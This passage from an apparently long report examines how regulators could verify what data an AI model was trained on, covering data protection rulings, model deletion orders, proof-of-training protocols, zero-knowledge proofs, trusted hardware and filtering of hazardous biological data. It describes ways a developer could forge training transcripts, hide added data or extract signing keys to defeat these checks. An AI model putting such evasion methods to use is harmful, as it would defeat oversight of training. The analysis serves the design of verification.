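Two of the seven authorities' inquiries included a technical test, but neither test established what a model had been trained on. None of the authorities reported searching a training dataset or running a membership test. They seldom needed to, because the companies admitted using the data and disputed only whether that was lawful. Relying on such admissions would not work with a developer that denied using the data.

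Better records would help investigators. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft suggests that developers map and inventory what they collect, set precise collection criteria, and timestamp the data. An authority could compare such an inventory with the stored files, but would still have to establish that the developer trained on those files and no others.

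### Whether a model contains personal data

A data protection authority's power to order the erasure of personal data covers a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not contain personal data. In its view, the weights record relationships between fragments of words, and a model that writes someone's name assembles it from those fragments. It accepted that researchers had extracted training text from models, but argued that such attacks may take too much effort to count as reasonably likely under the law.

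The Hamburg paper therefore concludes that merely storing a model does not count as processing personal data. Under its reasoning, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. A company may also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, provided its own use complies with the law.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at Ireland's request. It held that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from it, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

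The Board lists the evidence that a developer can offer:

- how it chose its sources, and what it filtered out or pseudonymised before training
- privacy-preserving training methods, such as differential privacy
- audits of the model's design and code
- tests of the model against known attacks, including membership inference, extraction of training text and reconstruction of records
- documents such as a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and the measures against them

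If the documents do not let the authority confirm that the measures work, it may find that the developer has failed to show compliance.

The evidence on memorisation supports the Board's view for people described in the same words on many web pages, while Hamburg's account fits the much larger number who appear only once or twice. The Board's standard is hard to meet because failed attacks are weak evidence of anonymity and developers rarely train large models with differential privacy from start to finish.

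More recent guidance may narrow the gap between the two positions. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, also from July 2026, treat identifiability as relative, so the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A model might then count as personal data for a developer that holds the training corpus, but not for a customer with no realistic way to extract personal data from it.

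### Deleting models

Opinion 28/2024 also states that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, if that is not enough, the whole dataset or the model. No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it cannot remove one person's data from a trained model (a process called unlearning), so it blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and the federal commissioner considered that this ended the unlawful use. But a company can withdraw a model from service without destroying its weights.

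The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further by ordering companies to destroy algorithms as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app, applied the same remedy to face recognition models that the FTC alleged were trained on millions of faces from customers' photos. Similar orders followed against the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. In January 2025, Korea's PIPC ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built on data that Kakao Pay had passed to it without users' consent.

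The FTC relies mainly on companies to confirm that they have complied with its orders. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand further records and seek penalties for a breach, but it appears to have published no independent check that any of these models was destroyed. In 2022, French regulators fined Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service from scraped photos, €20 million and ordered it to delete French residents' data. They fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had sent no proof that it had complied.

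An inspector could confirm that the weights are gone from the servers a company shows, but not that nobody kept a copy elsewhere. If the company had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve little. An authority that recorded a hash of the weights before deletion could identify an exact copy if one surfaced later. To recognise an altered copy, it would need to keep a sealed copy of the model for comparison.

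## Proofs tied to the training run

A regulator who has a developer's training data still needs evidence that it was used to produce the finished weights. In most proposals, the developer keeps a detailed record of the training run that is designed to be too hard to fake.

### Proof of learning and forged records

The idea began with disputes over who owns a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which a developer shows that it trained a model by handing over the data, the settings and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. A judge repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints to see whether it gives nearly the same weights. Someone who stole only the final weights has no such record, and making one was supposed to take at least as much computation as the original training.

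Researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. A thief can pick starting weights close to the stolen ones, so that little training remains to fake. A thief can also add calculated noise to the training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction. A judge who repeats these steps gets the declared result. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody had yet fixed this weakness in schemes based on retraining.

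Their own remedy has the judge work backwards from each claimant's checkpoints to construct artificial data that would produce a similar run. The judge then trains new models on this data and favours the claimant whose data gives the most accurate models. This suits an ownership dispute, where the judge can compare two records. A regulator usually has only one record, from a developer that did train the model and may be lying only about the data.

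Choi and colleagues designed proof of training data for that situation. They define it by two conditions:

- If an honest developer hands over the true record, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If a developer hands over a record that names any other dataset, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. The second condition must hold against every computationally feasible forgery, which is a stricter requirement than in proof of learning. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training the model, but a developer that used prohibited data has already paid for the training and might spend far more to hide what it did.

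### A seed derived from the data

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. A program generates them all from one number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same results. Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the texts, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses the short number r, which lets it run the same data more than once. Changing one character in any text changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the texts in the run.

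To write a text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that text. Those weights depend on the order of the texts, which the forger learns only after finalizing every text. The forger also can't choose convenient starting weights except by trying one seed after another. Choi and colleagues argue that this search would almost never succeed because a large network can end up in an enormous number of states. Their argument is informal, and they point out that it fails for the simplest models, which end up with the same weights wherever they start.

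The seed also determines which texts the developer holds back, because the developer does not train on the last texts in the shuffled order. These texts give the verifier a randomly chosen control set, which outside testers usually lack.

### Checking the transcript

The developer gives the verifier its training transcript. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. The verifier then takes these steps:

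1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash the dataset, derive the seed, and reject the transcript if the starting weights do not match it.
3. Sample about 1% of the texts in each segment and measure how much the model memorised them during that segment.
4. Look for sudden changes in the loss on the control set, and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
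5. Replay the suspicious segments and some random ones, and compare the resulting weights with the declared checkpoints.

The memorisation check works because a model briefly overfits to texts it has just trained on. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = (average loss on the control set) − (loss on d)

and track how much M rises between one checkpoint and the next. If the transcript is true, the texts in a segment should show their largest rise at the end of that segment. The verifier can test this by comparing each sampled text with the median rise across the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half the sampled texts would be above the median. If 65 out of 100 were above it, the chance of a result that high under a false order would be about 0.2%.

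The verifier can use the same measurements to limit how much declared data the developer could have skipped. The verifier first finds the threshold that a tenth of the control texts fall below. Texts that the developer skipped should behave like control texts, so about a tenth of them should fall below it too. If only 1% of a segment's texts fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 10% of the segment.

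Replays never match exactly, because graphics processors (GPUs) introduce small random differences. If Wᵢ is the declared checkpoint and Ŵᵢ the replayed one, the verifier accepts the segment when

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The check compares the gap between the two results with how far the weights moved during the segment. With a higher ε, it wrongly rejects fewer honest developers but accepts more forgeries.

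Apart from replays, the checks take about 1.3% as much computing as training. The verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% of the texts, and computing the loss on a text takes about a third as much work as training on it. Replaying 2% of the segments would add 2%.

### Experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact data order. When the declared data was true, memorisation peaked on average at the matching checkpoint. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

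They then simulated four kinds of false transcript with GPT-2:

| False transcript | How they simulated it | Memorisation check | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glued | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly | The weights jump at the join |
| Interpolated | Blended the fifth checkpoint into the final one in small steps | The expected peaks are missing | The loss on the control set looks normal |
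| Added data | Put 50% more similar text, or 5% more computer code, into one segment | No sign | The weights move too far, and a replay does not match |
| Missing data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The limit on skipped data rises, even at 5% | A replay should not match |

The memorisation check found all the forgeries except added data, the forgery that matters most for an exclusion claim. The verifier can measure memorisation only of texts it knows about, and a developer that trained on prohibited material would leave it out of the transcript. Only the movement of the weights and the replays can then reveal it. A developer could also replace some declared texts with prohibited ones, so that each segment contains the right amount of data and the weights don't move unusually far. The check for missing data might flag such a segment if the developer replaced enough texts.

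### How many segments to replay

When nothing looks suspicious, the verifier has to choose segments at random. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays 20. If the developer altered 500 of them, the chance that all 20 replays miss is less than one in a million. If it altered only 5, the chance that a replay includes at least one of them is

1 − (980 × 979 × 978 × 977 × 976) / (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 9.6%

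To raise the chance of detection to 95%, the verifier would have to replay about 450 segments, or nearly half the training run. The calculation also assumes that a replay always exposes an altered segment. A few extra documents among billions of tokens might change the weights by less than the random differences between GPUs, so the altered segment would pass.

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. They also warn that a developer might hide larger changes by secretly lowering the learning rate (the constant η that sets the size of each step).

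Replaying a segment also requires hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could replay a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a smaller piece of that segment and repeat the process until the piece was small enough to check on its own machines.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update as it happens, using software that runs alongside the training program on the developer's computers. For each update, the software stores hashes of the batch of data and of the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next). It also stores a sketch of the weights before and after the update.

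A sketch is a short summary of the model's weights. Computing one takes far less time than saving a copy of the weights. The software multiplies each weight matrix θ by a matrix Q, whose columns are a few fixed random directions, and hashes the result. If Q has l columns, any change to θ that leaves θQ the same must alter more than l weights in every row it touches. A developer therefore cannot evade the sketch by altering only a few weights.

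The records form a chain. Each contains a hash of the previous record and a signature from a key that the software uses once and then replaces, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. After recording an update, the software derives a random number from the record to decide whether to rerun that update from the declared data. It reruns about 1% of updates, and the developer cannot tell in advance which ones. The software also measures the size of the update program, so the developer cannot hide training data in the code.

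Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier doesn't need a GPU cluster, because it reads the finished chain and does no training. When they secretly swapped, added or removed data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour, the system nearly always detected it.

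They spread these changes evenly across the run, which makes detection easier. If the software repeats 1% of updates and the developer alters k of them, the chance of escaping is about 0.99ᵏ. A developer that altered 460 updates would be caught 99% of the time, but one that altered 10 would escape 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues used 491,520 tokens per update in their GPT-2 run, so ten updates of that size could hold about 50 books. The proven guarantee is weaker still against a developer that edits the weights directly while keeping the sketch and the optimiser's state unchanged, because the software then compares only one randomly chosen weight per repeated update. Liu and Sharma tried to find such edits for a model with 100 million weights, and the system detected every attempt that changed the model's behaviour meaningfully.

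### Whether a witness can show exclusion

Liu and Sharma say their system allows "exact queries of both data inclusion and exclusion". The chain stores a hash of every fixed-length sequence of consecutive tokens in each batch. Someone with a copy of a text can hash it the same way and search for a match. If there is no match, and the developer used only the recorded data, the model did not train on that exact wording.

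This works for a known text but, like the sentence hashes in Bartz v. Anthropic, it misses paraphrases, and even a change of formatting can make it fail. To check for a whole category, such as detailed virology methods, the verifier would have to hold a copy of every text in that category or read the training data.

The claim also depends on how much the developer discloses. Full exclusion queries need what Liu and Sharma call "open training", in which the developer reveals its training data, procedure, settings and weights. When the developer reveals only the weights, Liu and Sharma claim only to verify that the questions used to evaluate the model were not in its training data. Commercial developers disclose much less than open training requires, even under the EU template.

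A larger weakness is that the software runs on machines controlled by the developer it is supposed to check. Liu and Sharma protect its signing keys with an obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that the developer can run it but can't work out how it functions. They assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify this program without breaking the chain. A developer that managed to do so could sign a false record that passed every other test.

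Obfuscation of this kind has a poor history. In 2004, cryptographers broke the early design that Liu and Sharma cite, which hid an encryption key inside software. Liu and Sharma describe their protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort". Their formal security proof allows a cryptographic proof to replace the obfuscated program, but the fast version they measured does not use a cryptographic proof. The current system seems good enough to catch researchers who exaggerate their results, which is its main purpose. It is much less convincing against a state or a large company with a strong motive to break it.

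### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's machine. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights. The developer then writes a training step as a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

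Most of a training step consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

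Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is very slow. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma put its proving time at under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review later systems that handle larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. One of them, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single update for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the update itself.

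*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update and ties each proof to a commitment to the dataset. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported, so it is hard to tell whether this is an advance on VeriLoRA. They also review zkLLMPoT, which needs the same amount of computation however long the training was, because it proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. That proof doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

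These systems are a long way from proving a full pre-training run, because every weight changes at every update and a large run has many updates. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cited an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They also noted that these methods replace the GPU's arithmetic with a simpler version, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

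One proposal is to prove only a random sample of the run. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of its dataset, starting weights and model design. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while the auditor's device recorded the traffic between the computers. The auditor would then choose random entries from the results of random steps, and the developer would prove that those entries were correct. Checking 4,605 entries of a result would miss an error affecting 1% of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the error affected one entry in a million, the same check would find it less than 0.5% of the time.

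Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the GPUs would have to give identical results every time. They expect a usable prototype within about three years, but nobody has built the system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. One is proving backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a million or more weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. This seems to conflict with zkDL and VeriLoRA, which they also discuss, unless they mean proofs of the exact arithmetic that GPUs perform.

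### Trusted hardware

A chip can also provide evidence about a training run. Some processors include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), such an area can keep a program's data secret and give assurance that the program ran as intended. For each segment of training, the chip would sign a statement with hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights. A verifier could follow these statements from the first segment to the last.

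Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, because the chip runs the ordinary calculation and does not have to prove it. However, there appear to be no published measurements of a complete training run certified by trusted hardware, so the overhead at scale is uncertain. The verifier also has to trust the company that made the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for agreements between states, since only a handful of companies make such hardware. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years.

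A developer also has physical access to its own machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the keys that Intel's protected areas use to sign their statements. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory. A developer with such keys could sign a false statement about its data. Verifiers would need seals, cameras or inspections to prevent tampering, and those are easier to arrange at a few large data centres than across every computer a developer owns.

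| Approach | Largest model tested | Added cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript checks by Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus replays | Access to all the data and weights |
| Training Witnesses by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | An obfuscated program on the developer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proofs with VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights, add-on only | About 1,000 times the training time | Cryptography and a correct description of the training step |
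| Trusted hardware | No published training run | Unknown | The chip maker and the physical security of the machines |

### Reinforcement learning and other gaps

To calculate Choi and colleagues' seed, the developer must have its data before training starts. If data arrives in large batches, the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch. Reinforcement learning is a growing part of how developers train their best models, but this approach does not work for it because each of the model's attempts at a problem depends on its current weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning to future work.

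Software that records batches as they arise could log the attempts, but the verifier would still have to check that the model made them and that the rewards were genuine. A reward may depend on a human judgement or a web page. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no zero-knowledge method covers every calculation that depends on such outside sources in a standard theoretical model. They also showed that this limit no longer applies if the source signs each answer, which a testing service could do more easily than a crowd of human raters.

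Secrecy is another obstacle. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes and supply the full files on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI systems inspect sensitive material and release only a harmless result, such as a yes or no. It estimates that this is one to four years away, and warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data, but according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system to keep the model's design private.

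A developer could also start from a model it had already trained on prohibited data. The seed prevents this when a run is supposed to start from random weights. But developers often fine-tune existing models, so the verifier would need a transcript of every earlier run, back to the random start. Training Witnesses gives no guarantee about the starting weights. Liu and Sharma assume that a developer could not hide unlimited information in them because the verifier can inspect them, but nobody can read a list of training texts from a set of weights. Even a complete series of transcripts would not reveal what went into another company's model whose outputs the developer trained on. It also would not rule out a second model trained in secret.

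Finally, a hash does not show that a file's label is accurate. A developer could label a file "encyclopedia articles", fill it with pathogen research, train on it and produce a valid proof that it used that file. A verifier who can read the file would notice, but one who sees only hashes would need other evidence of its contents, such as a proof that an agreed classifier found nothing suspicious. Websites could sign the pages they serve to show where data came from, but Allen and colleagues note that evidence of origin does not make the data correct.

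A trusted supplier of training data would avoid much of this problem. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a national data trust that would collect training data, license it to commercial developers and check that they used nothing else. The trust would know the contents of every file it supplied and could keep each file's hash, so a developer could not pass off a different file under the same name. Developers would have to stop collecting their own data, and the trust would have to supply web pages as well as the private conversations, commissioned answers and synthetic text that developers now use.

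## Checking that hazardous biological data was excluded

A government might forbid developers to train AI models on data that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. To check compliance, a verifier would need a clear definition of the forbidden data, a way to find it in a corpus, and proof that the developer trained on that corpus and nothing else. Training transcripts are meant to supply that proof. The forbidden data is much easier to define and find for models trained on biological sequences than for language models.

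### Models trained on biological sequences

Some AI models are trained on genome or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. The developers of two such models left out viral data as a safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others). ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

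Most sequences come from public databases, where each entry has an identifier and a species label. A verifier can check the labels against a public list of viruses and their hosts, then compare the sequences with known viral ones to catch mislabeled entries. Evo 2's developers published their training data, so anyone can run these checks, though they would still have to trust that the weights came from that data.

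The claim also needs to specify exactly what was excluded. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used Evo 2, among other models, to design new viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. This didn't contradict the developers' claim to have excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Bacteria are not eukaryotes, so the training data could include viruses that infect them.

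Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, showed how much the range of excluded data can vary. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on UniRef50, a public database that lists one protein from each group of similar ones. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. Their widest removed 4.8%, covering every viral protein and close relatives that the database does not label as viral. A developer using either filter could truthfully say that it had "excluded viral data". The researchers also had to correct some of the species rules by hand, so a verifier should ask for the final list of removed entries as well as the filtering rules.

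Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 across 31 viral tests. A single virus family accounted for most of the loss. Larger models lost more, and filtering out some virus families had little effect on performance on the others. A rule that excludes only listed families would therefore probably affect little else, but it would also offer little protection against a family missing from the list.

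Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was not a durable safeguard once someone had the weights, and Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also concluded that filtering is not enough on its own. A verified exclusion claim therefore covers the model the developer trained, but not versions that others make from it.

### Text about biology

Language models are harder to check because text has no species label. Relevant facts may be in a research paper, a lecture, an exam or a news report, and much of the same material teaches medicine and ordinary biology. Even single words can be ambiguous, such as "virus", which may refer to an infection or to malicious software (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*).

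Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders can confirm very little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' public statements and found several that mentioned filtering harmful content out of pre-training data. None gave precise details of what the developer removed, how it did so, how much it removed, or how it tested the result. The EU template does not require such details for lawful material.

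### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter and published most of the details that developers leave out. Their pre-training corpus had about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens, and a later stage added 50 billion tokens with more science and question-answering text. They wanted to remove knowledge that stands in for dangerous biology without being dangerous itself. The filter worked in two steps:

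1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 research papers that experts had selected, and the researchers narrowed these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
2. A smaller model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and judged which ones really concerned the unwanted topics.

The strong version skipped the second step and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pre-training documents and 9.36% of later-stage documents. The weak version did the same in pre-training but used both steps in the later stage, where it deleted 4.96%. Even using both steps throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

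In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. That second figure would be lower in real use, because targets made up more than a third of the test documents and are much rarer on the web.

When the researchers used both steps and deleted only documents that the second model rated more likely than not to be relevant, they removed 0.94% of the pre-training documents, about a ninth as many as with the blocklist alone.

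The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on this stand-in knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, which measured how probable the model found each option without showing it the options together. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

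| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, completion | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing on the completion test, and lost little or no general ability. They still beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. The results come from small models. The researchers stopped when the unfiltered model answered about half of the original questions correctly, and that model was weaker than other open models of its size.

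The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on related text, about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had survived. O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores.

Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when shown the abstract with each question. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to have excluded a body of research from training, even though its model could use the same research through a web search.

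### Filtering parts of documents

In 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous biological knowledge. They filtered tokens because an otherwise harmless document can contain a few sentences of the material to be removed. They note that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in a corpus that was supposed to be English.

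They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the training compute about 30-fold, and replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. The model's knowledge of general biology fell slightly, but its knowledge of other subjects did not.

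Token filtering would complicate an audit because the harmless parts of each document stay in the corpus. A verifier who searched the original files would find forbidden passages that the model had never learned to predict, so the developer would have to hand over a record of which tokens it removed. In another version of the method, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. A rule against "training on" certain text would have to state whether this counts as training.

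Rathi and Radford also warn that some text can improve a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. A rule can forbid identifiable content, but nobody can list in advance everything that might contribute to a dangerous ability.

### An audit of ten billion documents

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are prohibited. Its filter catches 99% of the prohibited documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It misses 1,000 prohibited documents and discards about 100 million harmless ones. About one in 1,000 of the discarded documents is prohibited, as is about one in 10 million of the 9.9 billion that remain.

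A verifier could read a random sample of the remaining documents. If a share p of them is prohibited, the chance that a sample of n documents contains no prohibited documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a verifier who finds none can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

| Documents read, none of them prohibited | Upper limit on the prohibited share | Prohibited documents that could remain |
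|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 9,900 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 990 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 10 |

Finding no prohibited documents in a sample of 30,000 would not show that the developer had removed any. It would only limit their share to about one in 10,000, which allows for almost ten times as many as the developer started with. To show a share below one in 10 million, the verifier would have to read 30 million documents, which would take 250 people a year if each read one document a minute.

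The developer in this example would also probably fail the test, because a sample of 30 million documents would contain about three of the 1,000 prohibited documents it missed. To have a 95% chance of a sample with no prohibited documents, it could leave at most about 17 in the whole corpus.

An automated classifier could do most of the reading, but it must not miss the same documents as the developer's filter. Running that filter on the remaining documents would find nothing, because the developer has already deleted everything it flags. The 3/n limit assumes the verifier recognises every prohibited document it reads. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles.

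Auditing the filter itself would take far less reading. The verifier could run it on 3,000 documents known to be prohibited, and a filter with 99% recall would miss about 30 of them. The verifier could then read 100,000 of the discarded documents, find about 99 prohibited ones, and estimate that the developer had discarded 99,000 in all. If the filter misses 1%, the number still in the corpus is

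99,000 × 0.01 / 0.99 = 1,000

Chance variation in the two samples would put the estimate between about 600 and 1,400. One person could do the reading in a year.

This method works only if the test documents resemble the prohibited ones in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-selected documents were nearly all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to make the labelled set more like the web. Their blocklist would also have been of little use on text in other languages, which commercial developers collect in large amounts.

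The method also assumes that the developer is honest. Only evidence from the training run could show that the developer had not separately trained on some of the discarded documents.

A few missed documents may not matter much if the developer is honest. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2% of the target documents in tests, and the model trained with the strong filter still did no better than guessing on the completion test. Models seldom learn much from text that appears once, but a dishonest developer could deliberately include the same 1,000 documents and repeat them many times.

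### Keeping the list secret

A verifier may not want to tell the developer exactly what it is looking for, because a list of the most dangerous papers or sequences would help someone planning an attack. The documents that a good filter removes would help too. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed, even though these contained only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

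A broad rule avoids some of this difficulty. "All viruses that infect eukaryotes" is a public category, and a list of its members doesn't reveal which are the most dangerous. But a broad rule makes models less useful for research on vaccines and treatments. A narrower rule would interfere less with this research, but its list would be more sensitive.

The verifier could give the developer hashes of the forbidden items instead of the items themselves. This protects the list poorly because many of the items are public. A developer could hash every sequence in a public database and identify the dangerous ones by checking which hashes are on the list.

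A cryptographic method called private set intersection prevents this. It relies on a way of scrambling hashes with a secret key so that scrambling with key A and then key B gives the same result as B and then A. The check could work like this:

1. The developer hashes its documents, scrambles the hashes with its key, and sends them to the verifier.
2. The verifier scrambles them again with its own key.
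3. The verifier hashes its forbidden items, scrambles the hashes with its key, and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer scrambles these with its key too and returns them in the same order.
5. The verifier compares the two sets of doubly scrambled hashes, which match only where the original items were the same.

The verifier learns which items on its list are in the corpus, and the developer learns only how long the list is. The developer could still submit a false corpus, so the verifier should require the same hashes that the developer committed to for its training run. The verifier could also add a competitor's documents to the list to find out whether the developer has them. A neutral body could prevent this by approving and signing each entry.

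Matching works best for sequences because the verifier can hash short, overlapping stretches of them, and a close variant of a hazardous sequence will still match in many places. If the stretches are too short, harmless sequences will also match.

Hash matching works less well for ordinary text because it misses paraphrases. A verifier would need a classifier that recognises hazardous biological content, and would have to run it where neither side could copy the other's files. The classifier would be sensitive too, since anyone who obtained it could use it to search the web for dangerous documents.

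### Controlling the data at its source

Some researchers would rather restrict the most dangerous data before developers can collect it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much the data is expected to help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | Kind of data | Main access control |
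|---|---|---|
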